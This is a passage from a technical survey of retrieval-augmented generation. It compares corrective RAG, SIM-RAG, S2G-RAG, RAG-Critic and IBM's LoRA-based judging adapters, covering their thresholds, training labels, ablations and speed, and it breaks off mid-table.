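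The lower threshold is less extreme in practice than it looks, because the scores cluster near the ends of the scale. Yan and colleagues gave these "polarizing scores" as the reason for the threshold values in the first version of their paper. In the 2026 reproduction, which used the same evaluator and thresholds, 54.4% of PopQA questions triggered Correct, 27.4% Ambiguous and 18.2% Incorrect.

Near the bottom of the scale, the choice between Incorrect and Ambiguous may make little difference to the final prompt, because the system also filters strips. A passage that scores −0.98 as a whole will probably yield only strips that score below −0.5, which the system discards. The generator then receives only web text, as it would have under Incorrect.

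Yan and colleagues used different thresholds for different datasets:

| Dataset | Upper threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (short facts) | 0.59 | −0.99 |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 0.5 | −0.91 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) | 0.5 | −0.91 |
| Biography (writing a person's life) | 0.95 | −0.91 |

A highest score of 0.8 triggers Correct on the first three datasets but Ambiguous on Biography. A highest score of −0.95 triggers Ambiguous on PopQA and Incorrect everywhere else. Because a score has no fixed meaning across tasks, an operator with a new collection has to find new thresholds. The first version of the paper describes a procedure that picks the values with the best accuracy on the training set after a penalty for false positives. The October 2024 version describes the thresholds only as set empirically.

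Even a carefully chosen threshold may not work as intended on new questions. *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (2026) examines a related threshold, which determines whether to retrieve at all. The researchers chose values meant to trigger retrieval for half of the questions, then applied them to new questions from the same datasets. Retrieval exceeded that share in 65.7% of the selected trials on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and in 28.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A more cautious rule reduced retrieval but also somewhat reduced accuracy.

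Developers still tune such values by hand. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a system at a scientific facility that scores each draft answer and retrieves again if the evidence looks weak. The developers set the score's weights from operational experience and gave relevance the most weight. One rule triggers correction when less than half of the retrieved evidence supports the draft, and staff can at least understand and debate that rule.

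### Where the training labels come from

To train the evaluator, Yan and colleagues needed many labelled question-passage pairs. They used PopQA, which records the title of the Wikipedia page about each question's subject. They labelled a retrieved passage 1 if it came from that page. For negative examples, labelled −1, they sampled at random from the other passages retrieved for the question. These resemble the question, which makes them better training examples than random text would be.

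The first version of the paper presents this as an advantage over Self-RAG, whose critic learned from GPT-4's labels, because the evaluator needs no extra annotation by people or language models. This is true only for datasets that record the source page. Most companies' document collections don't come with questions matched to titles, so someone would have to produce them.

A title is also only a rough guide to relevance, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. A paragraph about Henry Master Feilden's children counts as positive because it comes from the right page, even though it does not give his occupation. A page listing the members of Parliament for Blackburn might answer the question and still count as negative. Passage B would also be negative, because PopQA's record refers to the politician. Neither the question nor passage B shows this, so such examples can only teach the evaluator to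 guess which namesake a question is likely to mean.

A passage can also be relevant without being useful to the generator. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) kept the generator and its instructions fixed on 2,724 questions and varied only the order and selection of passages. Relevance did not reliably predict answer quality, particularly when the generator received several passages. An evaluator that reproduced its relevance labels perfectly could therefore still choose a poor set of passages for a particular generator.

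### How accurate the evaluator is

Yan and colleagues compared their evaluator with ChatGPT on the passages retrieved for PopQA. The task was to determine whether the retrieval was good.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5-large | 84.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 58.0% |
| ChatGPT, told to think step by step | 62.4% |
| ChatGPT, given four worked examples | 64.7% |

This result is good evidence that a small model can learn a narrow judging task, but much weaker evidence that small judges are better in general. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, of which Yan and colleagues kept 1,399 for testing and used the rest for training. The evaluator had not seen the test questions, but it had trained on thousands of others with the same wording, such as "What is X's occupation?" or "In what city was X born?", while ChatGPT was given at most four examples.

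The two judges may also have had different tasks. ChatGPT was prompted to judge whether the document has "exact information to answer the question", while the evaluator was trained to predict whether a passage comes from the subject's page. If the test used the same title-based labels, ChatGPT would have been marked wrong whenever it rightly rejected a passage from the correct page that lacked the answer.

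The 84.3% figure also covers only PopQA. Yan and colleagues used the same evaluator, without further training, on biographies, health claims and science questions, which differ quite a lot from PopQA in wording and type of evidence. When the 2026 reproduction applied the PopQA thresholds to ARC-Challenge, 88.3% of the questions triggered Ambiguous, so the evaluator hardly separated them.

Some developers have since replaced the small model with a large one and kept the rest of the design. LlamaIndex, which makes a toolkit for building RAG systems, uses GPT-4 as the relevance evaluator in its guide *Corrective RAG Workflow*. This avoids collecting labels and fine-tuning, but it gives up the small size that Yan and colleagues considered one of the main attractions. Their comparison with ChatGPT doesn't show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile today, because the model they tested is several generations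 old.

### What the ablations found

Yan and colleagues tested the parts of corrective RAG on PopQA by removing them one at a time. When they removed Correct or Incorrect, they treated the affected questions as Ambiguous. When they removed Ambiguous, they used a single threshold to divide all questions between Correct and Incorrect.

| Version | Self-RAG's generator | Plain Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
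| Full corrective RAG | 59.3% | 47.3% |
| Without Correct | 58.1% | 44.5% |
| Without Incorrect | 58.6% | 46.8% |
| Without Ambiguous | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Without refinement into strips | 47.0% | 38.9% |
| Without rewriting the search query | 56.6% | 44.8% |
| Without selecting from the web text | 53.8% | 44.0% |

The actions make surprisingly little difference. With Self-RAG's generator, removing any one of them lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Each score is based on 1,399 questions and has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so part of these effects could be chance, although all six removals lowered accuracy. Removing refinement lowers accuracy much more, by 12.3 points with Self-RAG's generator and 8.4 with plain Llama 2.

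Yan and colleagues added the Ambiguous action after early experiments with only two actions, in which the results depended heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. This was probably because the system switched completely between sources, however uncertain the score was. With a single threshold at 0, for instance, a score of 0.02 would keep the whole retrieved set and a score of −0.02 would discard it. Ambiguous lets the system use both sources when the evaluator is unsure. The reasoning is sound, but the measured benefit is only 0.8 points with one generator and 1.6 with the other.

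Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation also reports a test that forces the same action on every question. With Self-RAG's generator, always choosing Correct scored 56.7%, always Incorrect 48.5% and always Ambiguous 58.0%, against 59.8% for the full system. Ordinary RAG with the same generator scored 40.3%. Always choosing Correct refines the retrieved passages and never searches the web, so most of the improvement over ordinary RAG comes from filtering the text. Choosing between actions adds about two points over always choosing Ambiguous, which uses both the retrieved passages and the web. It also avoids a web search for questions that trigger Correct.

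Yan and colleagues present the separate judge mainly as a trigger for corrections, but on PopQA it is useful mainly as a filter. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because refinement both selects text and shortens the prompt, and the ablation does not separate the two effects. A version that kept five strips at random would have shown how much the evaluator's judgement contributes.

The results with plain Llama 2 deserve less weight than those with Self-RAG's generator because the full system's Llama 2 scores vary widely between experiments. It scored 39.8% in the main results of the first version of the paper by Yan and colleagues, 47.3% in the tests that removed parts, and 54.9% in the tests that forced one action. These gaps are more than twice as large as the effect of removing any action. With Self-RAG's generator, the corresponding scores stay between 59.3% and 59.8%.

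### The need for an evaluator

Yan and colleagues concede in their limitations section that although the method fits many RAG systems, "fine-tuning a retrieval evaluator is inevitable". They also worry that web searches may bring in biased or unreliable text, and plan to look for a more stable and reliable method.

Yan and Ling, who had worked on corrective RAG, soon tried to do without the evaluator. *RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) criticises corrective RAG and other systems that assess passages in a separate step. It argues that the step takes extra computing power, and that when an evaluator removes text, the generator depends on the evaluator's accuracy. RPO instead trains the generator to make the judgement itself. The model answers each question with and without passages, and the questions on which exactly one answer is right are kept for training, which makes the right answer more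 likely. An additional term in the training objective reflects whether the passages helped, and its sign depends on which answer was right. The resulting model beat ordinary RAG by 4 to 10% on four datasets with no extra component. However, it never outputs a relevance verdict, so an operator has no score to inspect or threshold to adjust.

The original team still uses separate judges, however. In 2026 Shi-Qi Yan and the same three co-authors published a new version of corrective RAG, in which an agent chooses among retrieval, web search and several evaluators. Some evaluators compare keywords, some compare meaning, and others are language models. Like the first version, which used a single external evaluator, the new one leaves the generator unchanged.

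## Separate critics that judge whether enough has been found

Corrective RAG's passage-by-passage scoring works when one passage can answer the question. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question that usually needs two: "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" A page about the film names the director, Chris Columbus, but not his birthplace. The evaluator would probably give it a high score, and the system would stop searching before it found the birthplace. If a passage about Columbus's childhood doesn't mention the film, an evaluator that has only the question and that passage can't tell that it's relevant.

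In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, Zhang (2026) describes questions that need several facts as conjunctions, because all the facts must be present. Neither the highest passage score nor the average can show that one is missing, so a judge of sufficiency has to read the question together with everything retrieved so far. Some designs also give the judge the generator's draft answer and its reasons for that answer.

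Stopping too late also does harm. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) found that the search agent Search-R1 kept searching on 70 of 200 questions after it had enough to give the right answer. On 10 of those 70, it ended with a wrong answer.

### Practising on questions with known answers

Yang, Rao and Zeng (2025), in *Knowing You Don't Know*, describe SIM-RAG, which adds a separate judge, called a critic, to an unchanged generator and retriever. To train it, they needed examples of search states labelled as good enough or not. Paying people to label them would be expensive, and the labels might not fit, because generators know different things and so need different passages for the same question. Instead, the system practises on questions with known answers and labels its own attempts:

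1. The generator reads the question and any documents found so far (none at first), then writes a draft answer and a rationale.
2. The procedure compares the draft with the known answer. It saves the question, documents, draft and rationale, with the label "accept" if the answers match and "reject" if they don't.
3. The generator writes a search query, the retriever fetches documents, and the procedure adds both to the context.
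4. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, even after a right answer.

Running T rounds for each of N questions yields N × T examples. Practice continues after a right answer, so the examples include later drafts that were wrong because further documents distracted the generator.

The *Home Alone* question might go like this, with invented drafts:

| Stage | Documents so far | Draft and rationale | Label |
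|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | None | Canada, because the director began his career there | Reject |
| After one search | A page on the film, naming Chris Columbus | Italy, because Columbus was born in Genoa | Reject |
| After two searches | The same page and one on Columbus the film-maker | United States, because he was born in Pennsylvania | Accept |

The second draft confuses the director with the explorer. A critic has a fair chance of catching this, because the rationale relies on a fact that is not in the documents.

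The critic is a fine-tuned Flan-T5, a relative of the model behind corrective RAG's evaluator, with either 783 million or 2.85 billion parameters. Training maximises

log P(label | question, documents, draft, rationale)

When the system is in use, the correct answer isn't known, so the critic predicts the label. If the critic accepts the draft, the user receives it. Otherwise, the system discards the draft, passes the rejection to the generator and searches again, up to a set number of rounds.

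Yang and colleagues used a small Flan-T5 model as the critic for two generators, one of which was GPT-4. On multi-hop questions, the critic worked better than having GPT-4 check its own drafts, even though Flan-T5 is weak at answering such questions. When trained to answer HotpotQA questions, it gets only 14.7% right, compared with 20.1% for Llama 3 without that training. Yang and colleagues argue that the critic has an easier job because it only has to assess whether the question, documents and draft fit together.

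### How often the critic is right

Yang and colleagues report the critic's verdicts on GPT-4's drafts for TriviaQA, which mostly needs one fact per question, and for two multi-hop datasets. The four figures for each dataset add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all cases. This includes the 60.3% for TriviaQA, which they describe as the critic's accuracy in accepting correct answers. The last three rows below give the rates calculated from these shares.

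| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right draft, accepted | 60.3% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Right draft, rejected | 13.0% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| Wrong draft, accepted | 3.7% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Wrong draft, rejected | 23.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Right drafts that the critic accepts | 82% | 45% | 53% |
| Wrong drafts that the critic rejects | 86% | 92% | 87% |
| Accepted drafts that are right | 94% | 70% | 59% |

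Much of the fall from 60.3% to 13.6% comes from the generator, which is right in 73% of the TriviaQA cases but only 30% of the HotpotQA ones. The critic also gets worse, rejecting about half of the correct drafts on the multi-hop sets.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the critic's verdict is correct 79% of the time, but a critic that rejected every draft would score 75%. Accuracy among accepted drafts is more informative, at 59% compared with 26% for all drafts. The critic is selecting better answers, though about four in ten of those it accepts are still wrong.

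The chance of a false alarm grows with each round, much as it does with each passage in corrective RAG, because one mistaken acceptance ends the search. On HotpotQA, the critic accepts 8.5% of wrong drafts. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four wrong drafts is about 30%.

Yang and colleagues tested how much a better critic could help by replacing the critic with an oracle that accepts a draft only if it matches the reference answer. On 500 HotpotQA questions, with up to six rounds, the oracle version reached 47.2% exact match. The version with the smaller critic reached about 30%, which was 10.1 points above the generator without retrieval. Better acceptance decisions could therefore raise exact match by up to 17 points. On the remaining 52.8% of questions, none of the drafts in the oracle version was correct, so the system would need better queries,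 a better retriever or a better generator.

### Naming the missing fact

SIM-RAG's critic can reject a draft answer, but it can't specify what to look for next. In S2G-RAG, the judge also describes what is missing. It reads the question and the evidence retrieved so far, without a draft answer, and classifies the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge adds one or more "gap items", each with a category, a target, a slot and a short description. If only the film page has been retrieved for the *Home Alone* question, a gap item could have "Chris Columbus" as its target and "country of birth" as its slot.

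The system adds the target and slot to the original question to make the next query. A language model then selects useful sentences from the new documents by number, so it can't reword them, and the system adds those sentences to the evidence. The loop allows up to four searches.

Li and colleagues give a real example, a question about a man the toxicologist Fredric Rieders testified against. The question describes him as having killed as many as 60 patients and serving three life terms in Florence, Colorado. The first gap item is the man's identity, and the search finds Michael Swango. The judge continues because nothing retrieved so far confirms his prison sentence. That sentence becomes the second gap item, and after the next search finds it, the judge rates the evidence sufficient.

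To train the judge, Li and colleagues ran the system on training questions and saved its intermediate states. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to use only the evidence provided, labelled each state. They removed labels that clearly conflicted with whether the retriever had found the dataset's listed supporting pages, which left 2,804 states, about half of them labelled sufficient. The judge is a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, separate from the generator and fine-tuned through an adapter.

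| Version, tested on HotpotQA | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full S2G-RAG | 43.3% |
| Untrained judge | 39.2% |
| Without sentence selection | 39.5% |
| Without the judge | 27.5% |

Removing the judge lowers the score by 15.8 points, but an untrained judge recovers 11.7 of them. Most of the benefit therefore comes from asking a model at every round whether the evidence is enough and what is missing. The ablation can't separate the effects of these two questions, because removing the judge removes both the stopping decision and the guidance for the next query. The fixed fields matter less, since exact match was still 41.5% when Li and colleagues wrote the gap into the query as free text.

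An exploratory experiment by Luo suggests that having the judge name the missing information also improves its verdict. Luo trained judges of this kind to stop Search-R1 early and tested them on 200 questions. Training on yes-or-no verdicts alone made the judge stop too readily, and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. Training the judge to name the missing information as well reduced wrong decisions to stop from 99 to 24 and brought accuracy back up to 35.5%.

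The S2G judge leans toward labeling evidence insufficient. On HotpotQA, it labeled the evidence sufficient when at least one supporting page was missing in 6.4% of all cases, and insufficient when every supporting page was present in 31.6% of all cases. Some of the 31.6% may not be errors, since the system can retrieve the right page and then fail to select the relevant sentence.

A judge's caution helps only if the system acts on it. In another printed example, about a historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York, the judge correctly found the evidence insufficient every time, but the system used up its searches and answered anyway, naming the wrong district.

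### Choosing a repair

The generator may have misread passages that already contain the answer, so more searching isn't always the right response. *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to diagnose the error so that the system can choose a suitable repair.

They collected wrong answers from 15 open models on nine datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B explain and label each error, without a fixed list of labels. After cleaning, about 4,000 distinct labels remained. A clustering algorithm grouped them, GPT-4o named the groups, and three people sorted these into broader categories. The resulting taxonomy has seven top-level types, including "incomplete information" and "inaccurate response", and 19 subtypes.

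The critic has 3 billion parameters and reads the question, the passages and the answer. It first learns to reproduce the verdicts and labels, then trains on pairs of outputs to prefer the correct diagnosis to one borrowed from another example. Some borrowed diagnoses mark a wrong answer as correct, and others give the wrong type of error.

If the critic finds an error, a planning model looks up the remedy in a table of error types. It then writes a short program from a set of five functions: retrieve documents, rewrite the question, split it into smaller ones, refine a document, or generate an answer. For one question about short-wave broadcasting, the critic's labels included off-topic content and incomplete information, and the program clarified the question, summarised the documents and generated a new answer.

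The ablation uses Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and reports F1 scores:

| Version | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 38.3 | 55.3 | 35.2 |
| Full RAG-Critic | 42.0 | 60.1 | 51.2 |
| Without the critic | 37.0 | 56.5 | 47.0 |
| Without automatic planning | 39.2 | 57.2 | 45.5 |

On the first two sets, which are mostly simple factual questions, the critic accounts for most or all of the gain over ordinary RAG. On HotpotQA, the system without the critic keeps 11.8 of the 16 points gained, and removing the planner hurts performance more. For multi-hop questions, breaking up the problem and trying again may matter more than an exact diagnosis.

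The critic is also worse at diagnosing errors than at detecting them. On Dong and colleagues' benchmark of 1,900 answers, it told right answers from wrong ones with 96.2% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for GPT-4o. For naming the error, it scored 65.2 out of 100 on the top level of the taxonomy and 42.4 on the second, still well ahead of the general models. The critic has an advantage on this benchmark, which uses the same taxonomy and much the same labelling process as its training data. Even so, the planner must often work from a partly wrong diagnosis.

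### What the critic learns from its labels

SIM-RAG's labels record whether the draft was right, not whether the evidence was enough. If the generator guesses "United States" for the *Home Alone* question before searching, the guess matches the reference, so the procedure saves an example with no documents and labels it "accept". Such examples are probably common, since Llama 3 answers 55.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly without retrieval. Conversely, if the documents contain everything needed but the generator still answers incorrectly, the label is "reject".

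A critic trained this way may learn when its generator tends to be right, perhaps from the subject of the question or the style of the rationale. Yang and colleagues partly intend this, since they treat sufficiency as depending on the generator's existing knowledge and call the critic "system-specific". This suits a user who wants a right answer after as few searches as possible, but not a reader who needs a source for each claim or a company whose documents are newer than the model's training data. The critic may also work poorly with other systems. When Luo applied SIM-RAG's released critic to Search-R1, it turned eight of 200 answers from right to wrong and corrected none.

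RAG-Critic has a similar weakness, because the process that labelled its training answers right or wrong had access to the reference answers.

Zhang's experiments indicate how often a system answers correctly without the necessary evidence. Zhang excluded questions that two language models could answer from memory, then made a "twin" of each remaining question by removing from the collection the passages that state a necessary fact. Search-R1 still answered 90.4% of the twins on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 81.5% on MuSiQue. It gave the original right answer on 17.6% and 15.1% of all twins, or nearly one in five of those it answered. Labeling by correctness would make all of these "accept". An audit estimated that the deleted fact survived elsewhere in the collection for only 2.6% and 4.6% of twins, so leftover evidence explains only some of the right answers.

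S2G-RAG avoids rewarding lucky guesses because its labels concern the evidence alone, although they depend on GPT-4o-mini really ignoring what it knows. Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, avoid training labels altogether. Their medical system uses an existing model that predicts whether one text follows from another, and checks each statement in the rationale against the passages:

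support score = supported statements / all statements

If the score is at least 0.7, the system gives its answer. Otherwise it adds the unsupported statements to the next query. This tests support more directly than SIM-RAG does, but an answer can pass with up to 30% of its statements lacking a source. The model also compares each statement with one passage at a time, so it may reject a sound conclusion that depends on two passages.

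A judge can read all the evidence together and still miss a gap. Zhang gave a language model all the retrieved passages and a list of the facts the question required, and it still answered 39.8% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA twins. When the model also had a table matching each required fact to the passage that stated it, it answered only 14.1%. It also answered fewer of the intact questions, 48.0% instead of 62.3%, but its decisions were better overall. A fixed rule that allows an answer only when the table contains every required fact reduced the share of twins answered to 8.2%, without another call to a language model.

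## Judges built as adapters on the generator

The judge in S2G-RAG uses an adapter on a separate 3-billion-parameter model that runs alongside the generator. An operator can also attach adapters to the generator itself, one for each type of judgement. The generator then writes answers with the adapters off and makes each judgement with the matching adapter on.

This design aims to combine the main advantages of the other two. It needs only one large model in memory, like Self-RAG, and it doesn't change how the generator writes, like corrective RAG. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) write in *Activated LoRA* that training one adapter for several tasks is much harder than training it for one, and that it would have to be retrained for each new task. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* compares separate adapters to the modules of a program, where an engineer can fix a faulty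 module without changing the rest.

### A small correction to a large model

The usual way to build such an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that transform the model's internal representation of each token. LoRA freezes these matrices and learns a correction to some of them:

W′ = W + BA

If W has M rows and N columns, then B has M rows and r columns, and A has r rows and N columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than both M and N. The product BA has the same shape as W, but developers train r × (M + N) numbers instead of M × N.

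Suppose one layer uses three 4,096 by 4,096 matrices for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Together they hold 3 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 50,331,648 weights. A rank-32 adapter adds 3 × 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 786,432 weights, about 1.6% of that number. A rank-8 adapter adds a quarter as many as the rank-32 adapter.

B normally starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts A and B until the model produces the right verdicts. When the system leaves out BA, it runs the original model.

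### IBM's library of intrinsics

Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe five adapters that IBM released in April 2025 for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model. They call the capability each adapter provides an intrinsic, after the functions built into a programming language. Developers use an intrinsic through a fixed interface, so IBM can change its implementation without breaking their programs.

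| Intrinsic | When it runs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewrite | Before retrieval | A question that makes sense without the earlier conversation |
| Answerability | After retrieval, before the answer | Answerable or unanswerable |
| Uncertainty | Before or after the answer | A certainty score from 5% to 95% |
| Hallucination detection | After the answer | A faithfulness score from 0 to 1 for each sentence |
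| Citation generation | After the answer | The passage sentences that support each sentence |

Answerability is a sufficiency judgement and hallucination detection a support judgement. This first library had no relevance judge for single passages.

The uncertainty score predicts whether an answer is right. It can be high when the passages lack the answer but the model can answer correctly without them, so it does not replace a support judgement. To make the adapter's training data, Greenewald and colleagues collected the base model's answers to questions with known answers. They trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether each answer was right, and the adapter then learned to reproduce the network's scores. On MMLU, a set of exam questions outside the training data, the average gap between stated certainty and accuracy was 6.4 percentage points, compared with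 20 for the base model.

The citation adapter can also annotate answers that other models wrote. On the ALCE benchmark, it did about as well on answers from Llama 3.1 70B as that much larger model did when citing its own sources. In this role the adapter is a separate judge, because its base model did not write the answer.

### How well the judges work

The answerability adapter was trained on conversations about government documents, some written by people and some generated by machine. Another language model checked the labels. Danilevsky and colleagues first tested the adapter's classifications alone. On SQuADRun, a set of single questions, it correctly identified 68.0% of the unanswerable questions and 87.2% of the answerable ones. On MT-RAG, a set of longer conversations, the figures were 89.3% and 82.4%. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters did worse on SQuADRun but slightly better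 on MT-RAG. The MT-RAG result may overstate the adapter's accuracy, because the adapter's training documents came from one of that benchmark's collections.

They then put the adapter into a working system. A retriever supplied five passages for each MT-RAG question, and the system replied "I don't know" whenever the adapter classified the question as unanswerable.

| Measure | Granite alone | With the answerability adapter |
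|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 8% | 37% |
| Answerable questions answered | 97% | 88% |
| Faithfulness on answerable questions | 75 | 70 |
| Joint score | 50 | 57 |

Faithfulness measures how well the passages support the answer. The joint score gives full credit when the model declines an unanswerable question, credit equal to the faithfulness score when it answers an answerable one, and no credit otherwise. Danilevsky and colleagues attribute the fall in faithfulness to the extra refusals, not to worse writing.

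The adapter helps, but the system still answers 63% of the questions it should decline, even though the adapter recognised 89.3% of such questions in the first test. Retrieved passages may be harder to judge because they resemble the question even when they lack the answer, though the experiment does not test this. On these conversations, rewriting the question to retrieve better passages raised the joint score by seven points, as much as judging the passages did, and using both adapters raised it to 61.

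Danilevsky and colleagues tested hallucination detection on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a benchmark of model answers with labelled errors. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the adapter gave at least one sentence a faithfulness score below 0.1. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two.

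| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 33.2% | 90.6% | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 61.6% | 76.3% | 68.2 |
| Granite 3.2 8B with adapter | 67.6% | 77.4% | 72.2 |

The adapter has the best F1, but about a third of the answers it flags are not hallucinated, and it misses nearly a quarter of those that are. The other figures come from the original RAGTruth paper, so they don't show how the adapter compares with current models.

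### Activated LoRA and the stored attention states

An ordinary LoRA judge saves memory, but it has to process the whole text again. When a model processes a text, each layer computes a key and a value for every token. For each later token, the model uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter and draws information from their values. The system stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. LoRA changes the matrices that produce them, so the generator's cache no longer matches what the judge would compute. Each judge therefore needs its own pass over the text with its adapter on.

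Greenewald and colleagues solve this with activated LoRA, or aLoRA. The system appends an invocation sequence, a few tokens that name the task, such as "answerability". The adapter takes effect only from there:

K = XW for tokens before the invocation

K = X(W + BA) for tokens from the invocation onward

X is the layer's input, and K holds the keys. The same rule applies to the values and to the queries, which attention compares with the keys. In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the invocation can't change the states of the tokens before it. For those tokens, each layer, starting with the first, receives the same input and produces the same output as in the base model. The judge can therefore use the generator's stored states for them without any loss.

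Suppose the generator has already processed 2,000 tokens of conversation and passages, and the invocation takes four tokens.

| Work before the first token of a verdict | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to process | 2,004 | 4 |
| Pairs of tokens to compare in each attention calculation | 2,009,010 | 8,010 |
| Tokens to process for five judges | 10,020 | 20 |

The time saved is much less than 500-fold, because even a four-token step has to run through every layer and the model still has to write the verdict. If an answerability judge reads the passages first, the generator can also reuse the states from before the invocation and reprocess only the judge's output, which is usually a word or a number.

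### Measured speed and accuracy

Greenewald and colleagues timed verdicts of 16 tokens on seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Activated LoRA was roughly 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary LoRA with 250-token prompts, and up to 35 times as fast with longer ones. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) added the method to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*. With 1,024-token prompts, the judge could reuse 84% of the states it needed from storage, while ordinary LoRA could reuse none. At 65,000 tokens, the judging step was up to 58 times as fast. The advantage shrank when many long requests arrived together, because the system ran out of memory and overwrote the stored states.

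These figures exclude the time the generator takes to write the answer. They also don't measure accuracy, because both groups timed adapters with random weights.

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested whether an ordinary LoRA adapter could get the same speed by reusing the base model's stored states. The test used a question-answering adapter on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At about 2,000 tokens, when the base model had already processed the text, reuse cut the time to the first token from 96 to 30 milliseconds. But the total time was 196 milliseconds with reuse and 188 without, and the answer score fell from 69.4 to 62.8. At about 8,000 tokens, reuse cut the total time from 582 to 265 milliseconds. Reuse therefore saves little total time on short contexts with a small model, and an adapter that has not been trained for it can lose accuracy.

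Activated LoRA trains under the same conditions in which it will run, and Greenewald and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as ordinary LoRA on average. When judging answerability on SQuADRun, it had an F1 score, averaged over both classes, of 82.2, compared with 77.4 for ordinary LoRA. On MT-RAG the two were almost equal, at 86.2 and 86.1. Activated LoRA did slightly worse at detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, catching 86.3% of them, compared with 89.8% for ordinary LoRA.

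They also compared the two methods on seven other tasks with four models. The median difference was zero, and ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 points higher on average. Individual results varied much more, so the small average difference may not hold for a particular judge. On a Hindi sentence-rewriting task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.1% with ordinary LoRA and 35.2% with the activated version.

Activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank than ordinary LoRA. Greenewald and colleagues explain that ordinary LoRA can alter the passages' keys and values to make the information it needs easier to find, whereas activated LoRA has to find that information in states the base model computed for general use.

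### The library in 2026

The Granite Libraries are IBM's current successor to the 2025 collection. IBM Research's *What's New in Mellea 0.4.0 + Granite Libraries Release* announced three of them in March 2026 for granite-4.0-micro, a small model. One contains adapters for RAG, one for safety and policy, and one for checking whether a response meets stated requirements. IBM has since released them for all its Granite 4.1 models. It also offers Granite Switch, an experimental toolkit that packages a base model with its adapters and turns on each adapter when a control token appears in the text.

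IBM's *Granite RAG Library* has six adapters. Four continue the earlier intrinsics for query rewriting, answerability, hallucination detection and citation. A new relevance adapter classifies a single passage as relevant, partially relevant, irrelevant or likely to mislead the generator. The other new adapter detects when a question has several valid interpretations and drafts a request for clarification. Given passages A and B, it could ask which Henry Feilden the user means.

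IBM Research reports that Granite 4.1 3B reached 51% balanced accuracy at checking requirements when prompted and 84% with the requirement checker adapter. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, so 51% is hardly better than guessing. A small model can evidently learn a judgement that it can't make from instructions alone.

### What the judge shares with the writer

Developers can change one judge at a time. IBM's *rag-intrinsics-lib*, an online repository of these adapters, has a separate folder for each task, with updates months apart. A new answerability adapter doesn't change the generator's weights, so the generator would write the same answer from the same prompt. But the adapter can change which questions reach the generator, so the operator still has to test the whole system. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that combining adapters can give puzzling results.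 One adapter might give an answer high certainty while another rates it as unsupported, and the developer has to decide which verdict takes priority.

The shared base is a more serious limitation. If the generator's representation of the passages doesn't clearly distinguish the politician from the explorer, an ordinary LoRA judge can learn to represent them differently, but an activated LoRA judge has to work from the generator's states. Reusing those states makes the judge faster, but may also make it more likely to fail on the same questions as the generator.

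An adapter can reach a different verdict from the generator using the same stored states. Granite alone declined 8% of unanswerable questions. The ordinary adapter raised this to 37%, and the activated adapter classified questions at least as well as the ordinary one. This suggests that the stored states often contain signs of missing evidence that the generator does not use. A trained judge can use those signs, but it can't recover a distinction that the base model has lost.

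An adapter also depends on a particular base model, because BA is a correction to one specific W. A new model has different weights and may have matrices of a different size. IBM therefore uploaded separate query-rewriting adapters for Granite 3.3 8B and for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. *GRAFT* (2026) shows how to start from an adapter built for another base, but this still involves further training. Developers can reuse the labelled examples for answerability and hallucination detection, because those examples describe questions, passages and answers. The uncertainty adapter also needs new labels, since its old ones record what the previous model got right.

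## Which design gives better answers

The most direct comparison of Self-RAG with corrective RAG uses the same generator for both. Yan and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model that Asai and colleagues had trained to write reflection tokens, and had their own evaluator correct the same retrieved passages before the model used them. They copied Self-RAG's scores from its original paper instead of running it again. They also combined the two designs by giving the generator the refined passages, the web text and a mixture of both, and using its reflection tokens to help choose among the sentences it wrote from them.

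| System | PopQA | Biography | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
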